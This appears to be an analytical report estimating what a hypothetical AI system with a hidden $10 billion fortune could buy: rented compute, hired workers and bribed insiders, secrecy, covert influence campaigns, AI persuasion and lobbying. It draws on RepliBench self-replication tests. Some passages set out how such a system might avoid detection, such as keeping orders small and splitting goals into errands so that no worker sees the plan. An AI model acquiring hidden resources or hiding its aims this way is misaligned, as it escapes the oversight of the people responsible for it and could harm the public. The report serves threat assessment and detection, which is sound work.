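SemiAnalysis found in March that chips for on-demand rental had sold out, and that customers had booked all new capacity due before August or September. When it looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Sellers could demand higher prices, longer contracts and more money in advance. Large customers usually sign for four or five years and negotiate directly with the provider.

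Even very rich buyers have struggled to get computing power. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It still had to buy some of its computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than its multi-year deals. TMTPost reports that these commitments accounted for $5 billion of its third-quarter bill.

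Anthropic's deal for the Colossus 1 data centre gives an idea of the premium. In May, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and for part of a second site. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.71 per H100-hour, nearly twice the November price. The true rate must be lower because the sum also covers part of the second site. At $5.71, $10 billion would rent only about 200,000 H100s for a year.

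Most of the large blocks of capacity are going to customers who commit years ahead. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's deals with SpaceX, which owns Colossus, had grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. By November, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure, and expected to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). A newcomer with $10 billion would be competing for the capacity these customers had not reserved.

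Building a data centre instead would not avoid the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Ten billion dollars would build about a quarter of that capacity, whereas OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Builders, electricity companies and local officials would also know about the construction.

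Shortages may ease, since Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, roughly five times as many as the $10 billion would rent at the November price. But the largest AI companies are also expanding, and Epoch AI thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI could be using much of the world's AI computing power within a few years if they keep growing faster than supply.

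Very large purchases, at least, would thus be easier to detect in the rental market than in the national accounts. An unknown company ordering 387,000 chips would be asking for more than 2% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI estimates was in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. Providers would notice such an order, whether or not their customer checks revealed who was behind it. They would have less reason to notice an order for 10,000 H100s, because AI laboratories routinely sign contracts for 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's newest chips at a time. Scarcity therefore limits the largest purchases much more than smaller ones, which can be enough for a single training run.

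### Could an AI system do the renting itself?

An AI system also has to find a provider, open an account, pay, install a model and keep it running. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests whether models could copy themselves and keep running without human help. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover getting money and computing power, copying model weights out of a secured system, installing them on new machines and maintaining them there.

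Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models the institute tested. Given ten attempts at each task, it scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and on the hardest versions of 9 groups. Ten attempts is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about half the time. A real system might be able to retry a failed installation, but repeated failures at a bank or a cloud provider could draw attention.

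The models could already rent and start machines from cloud providers. They had more trouble with providers' identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

Later results support the second point. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Those tests took place in controlled environments, where nobody was trying to find the copies and shut them down. The tested models are also at least a year old now, so current models may well be able to do tasks that those models failed. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capabilities implies that even the open-weight models of October 2026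 were about as capable at cyber tasks as the best closed models of spring 2026.

Renting a machine was thus one of the easier steps for an AI system, even in 2025. The institute noted that human assistance might make up for the skills the models still lacked, and a system with money could try to hire people to help.

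## What does it cost to hire people to act for an AI system?

People can do things for an AI system that software cannot, such as collect a parcel or unlock a door, but they cost more. At the token prices given earlier, an AI agent running around the clock costs about $6,000 to $19,000 a year, while a full-time employee on a modest American salary costs $50,000 before taxes and benefits. An AI system with a hidden fortune would therefore hire people mainly for work that needs a body, a legal identity or access to a particular workplace. Prices for ordinary work of this kind are advertised, but prices for disloyal acts, such as selling an employer's secrets, mostly become public through court cases.

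### The advertised price of an errand

RentAHuman, a website that opened on 1 February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how a hire is meant to work. A developer connects an agent to the site, and the agent searches workers' profiles by location and hourly rate. It then messages a worker or posts a "bounty", a listing that anyone can apply for. The site holds the payment until the worker sends proof, typically a photograph, and the agent approves it.

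Most of the work on the site was cheaper than the listings that made the news. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February. The median price was $25 per worker, usually for a whole task and not for an hour, and more than a third of the listings paid less than $10. News reports give higher prices, but odd listings attract reporters. Semafor mentions $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington, $75 to deliver CBD gummies and $100 to play exhibition badminton. Over a working year of 2,000 hours, those rates would come to between $60,000 and $200,000.

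Many people were willing to do the work. Becher reports that by March more than 590,000 people had signed up and there were 11,300 listings, or about 52 people per listing. According to JURIST's legal commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, the company's count had reached 776,000 by July. In early December, RentAHuman's front page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles.

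Those counts probably overstate how many people were available. According to PointGuard AI's *RentAHuman Agentic Marketplace Leak Exposes 187K User Emails*, a security lapse in March exposed 187,714 users' email addresses. RentAHuman claimed more than three times as many sign-ups that month. In February, a researcher named Christopher Helm downloaded 500,000 profiles from the site's unprotected database and found that more than 400,000 were duplicates, according to an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit. The investigation is summarised in Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI tools.

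The number of completed jobs is in dispute. Co-founder Patricia Tani told Becher that people had completed more than 5,500, but every profile Helm downloaded showed zero bookings. Both could be true if the booking count left out bounties, or if most of the jobs came after February. The snapshot of 20 February is consistent with very few completed jobs by that date. Its 303 listings offered 12,049 places, since one listing can seek hundreds of workers, and at most about 2.4% of the places were filled. Thirty-seven listings were marked "completed", but 35 of those listed no workers.

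*RentAHuman*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch. That doesn't show that anyone was hired either, because workers could pay $9.99 a month for a verified account, and about 2,000 of those subscriptions could have produced the whole sum.

WIRED reporter Reece Rogers tried the site for two days and wrote an article about it, which Ars Technica also published as *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). No agent contacted Rogers, even at a rate of $5 an hour. Rogers then applied for jobs instead, as The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes. Nothing came of an offer of $10 to listen to a podcast and post about it. An agent offered $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup, then sent ten messages in 24 hours when Rogers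 hesitated. A third job paid 50 cents for each flyer put up, but the contact changed the meeting place while Rogers was in a taxi, and the flyers were not ready. Rogers earned nothing, and every task was advertising for AI startups.

### How much of the hiring did AI systems direct?

Much of the demand on RentAHuman came from people. Within a week of the launch, jobseekers advertising themselves had overrun the board meant for agents' tasks, according to Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going*. Rogers found people closely managing some of the supposedly independent agents. Die Zeit investigated the best-known case, a bot called Memeothy that had reportedly hired several people. Three of them said they had contacted the bot themselves, on the social network X. The bot was also slow to answer the newspaper, which suggested that a person was writing its replies.

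Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of the 303 February listings (32.7%) to software connections rather than the site's web forms. One such account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, faster than most people could write them. That is good evidence of automation, but a person may have written the script or told an agent exactly what to post. The true share of automated listings could also be higher, because software can fill in web forms.

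A later count suggests less automation. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks listed on 31 May, all but one on RentAHuman. The sites labelled the requester as human for 676 tasks and as an agent or bot for 72, which appeared under 20 names. However, nobody had verified the labels, and in February RentAHuman had labelled 300 of the 303 listings as human even though software had posted 99 of them. The share of hiring that AI systems decided on themselves could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to a third or more.

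Better evidence that an AI system can recruit people comes from Andon Labs, which puts AI agents in charge of small businesses as an experiment. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that the company took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Fortune (2026) reports that another agent, at the company's café, advertised for a barista, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, all without human help.

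Andon Labs is the legal employer of the two full-time shop workers and guarantees their pay. An AI system with a hidden fortune would need a company to do the same. According to JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined something similar in 1986, a corporation that replaces its workers with machines, leaves its decisions to computers and buys back its own shares until nobody owns it. Dan-Cohen thought outsiders would hardly notice. People who worked for such a company could have ordinary contracts and payslips.

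### The price of disloyalty

The sums paid in recent American espionage cases are surprisingly small. According to the US Justice Department, a Navy petty officer took $14,866 in bribes from a Chinese intelligence officer and received 27 months in prison in January 2024. An Army intelligence analyst sold military information for about $42,000 and received seven years in April 2025. A Navy sailor earned more than $12,000 over 18 months of spying for China and received 200 months in January 2026.

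Hiring a saboteur can cost as little. In May 2024, a Ukrainian teenager set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius. Lithuanian prosecutors linked the attack to Russian intelligence and said the teenager had been promised €10,000 for it. A court sentenced the teenager to three years and four months in prison.

Bribes to company insiders can be much larger. Between 2012 and 2017, a fraudster bribed employees of the telephone company AT&T to unlock customers' phones. One employee received $428,500. AT&T put its losses at more than $200 million, and the fraudster was sentenced to 12 years in prison. In 2020, a Russian man offered a Tesla employee $1 million to plant malicious software on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, which alerted the FBI, and the man later pleaded guilty.

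The three American spies earned between $60 and $550 for each month of their sentences. Hardly anyone would knowingly accept that bargain, so they must have expected to get away with it or had motives besides money. Their pay is therefore weak evidence of what a more careful person would demand. Court cases also leave out people who were never caught, and they may have earned more.

Even so, $10 billion would cover about 238,000 payments of $42,000. There are not that many people with useful access, and anyone approached might report the offer. If one in five would do so, the chance of making ten offers without a report is 0.8^10, or 11%. A larger bribe might persuade some hesitant people, but the Tesla employee turned down more than twenty times as much as any of these spies received.

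### Why labour does not scale with money

At $50,000 per worker per year, a $10 billion fortune buys 200,000 person-years of work. Invested at 5%, it returns $500 million a year, enough to pay 10,000 people indefinitely. Hiring 1,000 people would cost $50 million a year, less than 0.02% of the $300 billion noise floor. If a front company without sales reported these wages honestly, they would not widen the gap between GDP and GDI. The same is true of spending on rented computing power.

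Person-years are a poor measure of what such a workforce could do. Workers have to be told what the job is, they ask questions when the instructions don't fit what they find, and some don't turn up. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that one employee of Luna's shop was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs pointed it to the shop's policies. Humans then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

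Workers can also cheat, and an AI employer has trouble checking their work because it has no body. Of the 779 tasks that YeckehZaare examined, 37% included a request for photographs and 31% a request for proof of the worker's identity. But a photograph can be old or fake. The employer can send a second worker to check on the first, but that adds to the wage bill, and the second worker may also be unreliable.

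Unreliability matters most when a project has many steps that all have to succeed. If a project has 20 steps, each done by a different worker who succeeds 95% of the time, the project succeeds only 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). Assigning two people to every step, either of whom can complete it, raises the figure to 95%, provided that their failures are independent. A rich employer can easily afford that, but there are then 40 people instead of 20 who might reveal the project.

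### How long could a large group keep a secret?

Suppose that each of *n* people independently exposes a project with probability *p* in any one year. The chance that a given person stays silent for the year is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them do is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of revealing the secret in a given year, the chance that the group keeps it for *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). With *p* at 1%, the chance of keeping it for one year is 90% for ten people, 37% for 100 and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. Higher pay improves the chance only if it lowers *p*, and each additional person hired reduces it.

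The value of 1% is invented, and real values are hard to find. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate *p* in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) from three secrets that eventually came out. The first was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Grimes assumed had involved 30,000 people for about six years. The second was the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence, which he assumed had involved 500 people for a similar period. The third was the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Grimes also assumed that each secret had an even chance of lasting as long as it did. Setting (1 − *p*)^(*nt*) equal to one half gives a *p* of about 4 in a million for PRISM and about 1 in 4,000 for the FBI.

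The table shows the chance that a group keeps its secret for one year under each value.

| Yearly chance that one person exposes the project | 100 people | 1,000 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (invented) | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 1 in 4,000 (FBI case) | 98% | 78% | 8% |
| 4 in a million (PRISM case) | 99.96% | 99.6% | 96% |

These numbers are too far apart for the formula to predict whether 1,000 people would keep a secret. Grimes's estimates of *p* may be too high because all three secrets came out, so the sample leaves out secrets that lasted. The PRISM estimate may also be too low, because the 30,000 people counted were roughly the NSA's entire workforce, and most of them probably knew nothing about the program. If only 300 had known, the same calculation would give about 4 in 10,000, a hundred times the original estimate.

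The assumption of independence is also doubtful. People who work together may keep quiet out of loyalty to each other, and one person who talks can lead investigators to everyone else. The chance of exposure depends on the project too. An employee who suspects that their employer is an AI system planning serious harm would have much stronger reasons to speak up than a clerk at an intelligence agency.

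### Workers who have nothing to expose

All of this assumes the workers know what they are part of. Someone who thinks the job is ordinary has nothing to expose. If only *k* of the *n* workers understand the project, the chance of secrecy becomes (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the size of the workforce hardly matters. In a human conspiracy *k* is at least one, because somebody has to know the plan, but with an AI system *k* could in principle be zero, because only the system would need to know it.

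JURIST makes the same point about RentAHuman, that an agent can divide one goal into many small errands so that no single worker sees the overall goal. The Manhattan Project is a precedent on a very large scale. It employed more than 100,000 people during the Second World War, most of whom did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. The American public learned about the bomb only after the first one was dropped on Japan. Soviet intelligence knew years earlier, partly from scientists who understood the work.

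The reply is strong for routine labour, including much of the paid work in an influence campaign, but weaker than it looks in other respects. Workers who don't know there is a secret have no reason to keep quiet about a strange employer, and what they say may mean more to an investigator than it does to them. They also complain when things go wrong. JURIST notes that it is unclear whom a worker could sue if an agent failed to pay, which leaves public complaint as the obvious remedy. Rogers's account of unpaid work appeared less than two weeks after RentAHuman launched. Workers who don't know what a task is for are also less useful, because they cannot tell when the instructions are wrong.

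Workers also can't be kept ignorant of wrongdoing when the act itself is plainly disloyal or criminal. An analyst who sells military documents knows that it is a crime, whoever the buyer is. Suppose an AI system spends $50 million a year to employ 1,000 people in ordinary jobs, who know nothing about the project, and bribes ten insiders with $42,000 each. The bribes add less than 1% to the first year's bill. If each insider has a 1% yearly chance of exposing the project and the other workers have none, the secret has a 90% chance of lasting one year and a 61% chance of lasting five.

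## What does an influence campaign cost, and what does it achieve?

An influence campaign tries to change what many people believe or do, often while hiding who pays for it. The people who write the posts or place the advertisements rarely need to know who the client is. Past covert campaigns cost very little compared with a $10 billion fortune. Their effects are much less clear, because it is harder to measure how many votes a campaign changed than to count its posts.

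### The price of a fake account

Most online platforms ask new users to confirm a phone number by entering a texted code. Vendors sell these confirmations in bulk to people who want accounts under false names. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a confirmation in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The researchers identified seventeen vendors, focused on the ten with the most web traffic, and use four at a time to calculate the index, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

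Over the year to July 2025, a confirmation cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. It cost $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, which the researchers attribute to SIM card prices and photo-identification rules. The worldwide average also varied by platform, from $0.10 on X and Instagram to $1.02 on WhatsApp.

These list prices are somewhat too low, because many purchases fail. When the researchers tried to confirm fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. If a buyer had to pay for the failures too, the 21% rate would raise the American average from $0.26 to $1.24 per account. A million accounts would then cost $1.24 million, or about 0.01% of the $10 billion fortune. Real networks can be much smaller. According to the university, one network on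 X had 1,140 accounts and used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Confirming all of those accounts at X's average price would have cost $114.

A new account has no readers, however, and the platform may soon delete it. Fake views don't reach anyone either. An earlier study, co-written by one of the index's creators, found that about ten euros bought some 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical post. Fake views are useful only if they lead a platform's ranking system, or a real person, to give the post more weight.

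The Cambridge team also examined prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Account prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the team found no link between prices and elections on Facebook or Instagram. The team thinks this is because Telegram and WhatsApp accounts show a phone number, so a campaign needs accounts with local numbers, whereas it can use Facebook accounts from anywhere. That is plausible, but higher prices don't show who was buying. An increase of 15% on $1.02 is about 15 cents, which would hardly deter a campaign.

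### What whole campaigns have cost

Unlike lobbyists and declared election spenders, covert campaigners don't publish accounts, so their budgets become public mainly through prosecutions and leaks. The best-known case is the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 presidential election. By September 2016 it was asking its funder for more than 73 million roubles (over $1.25 million) a month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*.

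That sum was for all of Project Lakhta, which targeted people in Russia and other countries as well as the United States, so it is not the monthly cost of interfering in an American election alone. The agency employed hundreds of people, of whom just over 80 worked on the American project in July 2016.

In a later criminal complaint, prosecutors alleged that Project Lakhta's proposed budget from January 2016 to June 2018 was more than $35 million, including more than $10 million for the last six months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Charged with Interfering in U.S. Political System*. Actual spending could differ from the proposed budget.

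Thirty-five million dollars is 0.35% of the $10 billion fortune in the example. Spread over two and a half years, it comes to $14 million a year, so the fortune's $500 million annual return could fund about 35 such operations at once, indefinitely. One operation's annual spending would be about 0.005% of the $300 billion noise floor. The indictment alleges that the funder disguised its payments as ordinary spending on software support.

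A more recent operation cost less. In *Propaganda Machine*, Peruchon and Layan (2026) analysed leaked documents from a Russian network known internally as "the Company". Former associates of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who funded Project Lakhta, ran the network before Russia's foreign intelligence service took over. Its budget from January to October 2024 was about $7.3 million for work in some 30 countries, an average of about $24,000 per country per month. Much of the money paid for articles in local media, at up to $600 each in Benin and $10,000 for one about Libya. A journalist in the Central African Republic wrote three articles at $50 each, which earned him or her more than a usual month's salary.

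The Company's documents are poor evidence of what it achieved. In Namibia, its operators forged a British letter to discredit the opposition before an election, and by their own estimate the story reached 1.7 million people on social media. Peruchon and Layan warn that the documents' writers exaggerated their successes, left out failures and sometimes took credit for other people's work. Records from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company that also works for the Russian government, have the same problem. VSquare reports that the agency claimed to have produced 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, but an agency with a bot farm can produce any number of comments, whether or not anyone reads them.

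### Did the Russian posts of 2016 change votes?

To measure an effect on voters, researchers need to know what people saw and how their views changed afterwards. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) uses data on both for 1,496 American Twitter users. The researchers surveyed the users in April 2016 and again just before the election, recorded how they said they voted, and collected the posts that appeared in their feeds.

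Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans could have had at least one Russian post in their feeds in the eight months before the election. But 1% of the respondents, or about 15 people, received 70% of the exposures. Strong Republicans, who were likely to vote for Donald Trump anyway, received roughly nine times as many as Democrats or independents. In the last month before the election, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

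People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move towards Trump in their votes or in their views on eight policy issues. Exposure was associated with an estimated fall of 0.18 percentage points in Trump's vote, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the interval doesn't quite exclude one that could matter in a close state. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, though Hillary Clinton would also have needed states that he won by wider margins.

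The study was not an experiment, so other influences could have masked an effect. Because a handful of committed partisans received most of the posts, we can learn little from the results about how undecided voters would have responded to as many posts. Eady and colleagues could not assess other platforms or the leaking of hacked documents. They also point out that a foreign campaign can succeed by provoking a domestic reaction. A long public argument about interference might damage trust in elections even if the posts persuaded nobody.

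Reaching people was nonetheless very cheap. If Project Lakhta had spent $1.25 million in each of those eight months, all of it on Americans on Twitter, it would have paid about 31 cents for each of the 32 million people it might have reached. The true figure must be lower, because the budget also covered other platforms and countries. Nobody can calculate a price per changed vote, because Eady and colleagues found no changed votes.

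### What a conversation with an AI system can change

The Internet Research Agency wrote for broad groups, with separate pages on topics such as immigration and Black Lives Matter. A language model can hold a separate conversation with each person, and several large experiments have measured how much these conversations change opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, the model moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group. These are points on the rating scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

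Persuasion on this scale does not require an expensive model. With extra training, a small open-weight model became at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. Tailoring also adds little. Giving the models personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average, whereas telling them to argue with facts and evidence added 2.3 but often made them somewhat less accurate. *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (PsyPost, 2026) describes trials in which neither personalised messages nor interactive chats did better than one generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found conversations 41 to 52% more persuasive than a written message, so the evidence on chats conflicts.

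AI systems are now more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with elite debaters, including four world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Their advantage seems to come from writing more, with 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

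Voters' choice of candidate is harder to shift. In an experiment that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, over 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot about the 2024 presidential election. Harris supporters moved almost four points towards Trump after talking with a pro-Trump bot, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points the other way, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Nature Asia notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so its effect in a real campaign is uncertain.

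People can also change their opinions without changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI system raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the system that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures, and much of the increase came from people who already supported the cause. A campaign may therefore be better at getting sympathisers to act than at converting opponents. Signing a petition takes little effort, so the result may not apply to riskier or more demanding acts.

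| Experiment | People | Effect soon after the conversation | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | 9.4 points of agreement on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 (US experiment) | over 2,300 | 2.3 to almost 4 points of candidate support | About a third after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, April 2026 | 14,779 | 12.8 and 19.7 points more petition signers | No follow-up reported |
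| Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026 | 6,923 | 12.9 points of agreement among those surveyed again | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

In the last row, which has the longest follow-up, the AI systems kept about 14% of their initial effect, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The same researchers ran a fundraising test in which participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional canvassers did, but four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. To influence an election, a campaign would need to hold its conversations shortly before the vote or keep having them.

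### The price of a changed mind

The researchers paid participants in all these experiments, but a real campaign must first find people willing to listen. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes the cost of finding them. Its two survey experiments had 10,417 participants in total. In the first, a chatbot raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained after five weeks. Because these figures are shares of people, they can be converted into a price per person.

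Chen and colleagues then spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to talk to a chatbot. Fifty-five people did. Including about five cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68. If 5% of these people still held the new view after five weeks, the cost per changed mind would be $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or $74. Offering people $1 to talk lowered that cost to $53, and recruiting through a survey company lowered it to $48.

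Nearly all of this cost goes on getting people's attention. Computing accounted for five cents of the $3.68, so even free AI would cut the cost per changed mind only from $74 to $73. Canvassers in the fundraising experiment earned £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation. An AI system can replace that labour for a few pence, but the campaign still has to attract people to talk to it.

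Chen and colleagues estimate that YouTube advertisements cost more than the chatbot, at $100 per changed mind, but the comparison depends on a doubtful assumption. Showing an advertisement costs about five cents per viewer at campaign prices. Twelve experts guessed what percentage of the advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would remain among ordinary viewers. Their median answer was 14%, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%, which reduces the effect from five points to 0.05 points. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect.

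With the experts' median answer, the advertisements would cost about $7 per changed mind, far less than the chatbot. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14% of its experimental size, each changed mind would cost roughly $340 to $530. The experts were judging advertisements, so nobody has good evidence for applying that discount to the chatbot, but the $48 to $74 range could be much too low. Chen and colleagues also call that range the price of a vote, though their experiments measured support for policies, and someone may change their mind about tuition fees without changing their vote.

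At $74 per changed mind, $10 billion would change 135 million minds, which is more than such a campaign could plausibly reach. In the trial that offered $1 for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement on Meta and 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If 130 million American adults responded at that rate, they would have 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 would change their minds. At the trial's costs, this would total about $4 million. A buyer with $10 billion could repeat the advertisements and offer larger payments, but would be trying to persuade people who had already ignored the first offer.

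*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the number of people who see a message deserves as much study as its effect on each of them. Exposure can depend on luck as well as money. RFE/RL reports that, in leaked records, the Social Design Agency claimed to have created a meme about Ukraine's president that got 86,000 reshares after Elon Musk shared it on X. The agency could hardly have counted on Musk's post when it planned its budget.

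### Could constant contact make attention cheap?

The strongest reason to expect AI to change these prices is that people may open an AI app anyway, for help with work or for company, so nobody would need to advertise for their attention. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argues that an AI system with a personal relationship to its users could persuade more effectively and at lower cost, with almost no human labour. The system could also address millions of people at once, so an idea would not have to spread from person to person.

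The conversations themselves would be affordable. At five cents each, a daily chat with one person costs about $18 a year, so the $500 million return on the fortune could pay for daily chats with 27 million people. Repeated conversations might also offset the decay seen in the experiments. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users learn to trust them.

We don't know whether the effects of repeated persuasion add up. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of one short article or video can last up to a week, but the researchers calculated that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of participants to detect accumulation. Each further conversation might add as much as the first, or only restore what had faded. Users might also stop trusting an assistant that kept returning to politics. Personal information had only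 a small effect on persuasion in the 2025 experiments, which is some evidence against the idea that knowing a person well makes them easy to persuade. However, those models had only a few facts about strangers, not months of conversation.

A hidden buyer would still have to make an assistant that millions of people preferred to the ones they already use, which is much harder and more expensive than opening fake accounts. Some campaigners are trying to influence the existing assistants instead. According to Jewish World Review, documents leaked from the Social Design Agency, covering May 2023 to April 2026, suggest that Russian operators now want to control the sources that search engines and language models use.

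The companies that run popular assistants are in a much stronger position, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that these companies could tilt public debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for. If a widely used assistant had political aims of its own, it would have the same access to its users without spending a hidden fortune.

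## What do lobbying and election spending cost, and what do they buy?

American law requires lobbyists and most election committees to report their spending, so these costs are easy to find, unlike the hidden budgets of covert campaigns. Lobbyists put a client's case to legislators and officials, while election spenders try to influence who the legislators will be. A $10 billion fortune would be enormous for either purpose, but how much policy it could buy is uncertain, and political scientists have argued about it for half a century.

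### The price of lobbying

Companies and other groups spent about $5.3 billion on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, a news and data service that analysed filings under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. The Hilltop (2026), a student newspaper in Washington, reports that OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, put the total above $5 billion for the first time. The $10 billion fortune could fund all federal lobbying at Bloomberg Government's figure for almost 23 months, and its $500 million annual return would cover about 9% of one year's spending. The 2025 total is less than 2% of the $300 billion noise floor.

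There is no full-year total for 2026 yet. Law360's *Firms See Mixed Q3 Lobbying Results Ahead Of Midterms* reports record third-quarter revenue at some firms and declines at others, so it is unclear whether the 2026 total will exceed 2025's.

Even the largest clients account for a small part of total lobbying spending. The National Association of Realtors spent the most in 2024, about $86 million, followed by the US Chamber of Commerce at about $76 million (OpenSecrets). The industry that spends the most is pharmaceuticals and health products, with $121.4 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $105.4 million in the second, according to The Fulcrum's *Pharma Industry and Ballard Partners Dominate the Lobbying Space*. Someone who spent 1% of the $10 billion fortune, or $100 million, on lobbying in 2024 would have been the largest single client.

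AI companies spend less than that, but their spending is growing fast. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the government watchdog POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. OpenAI spent nearly $3 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from all clients for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most.

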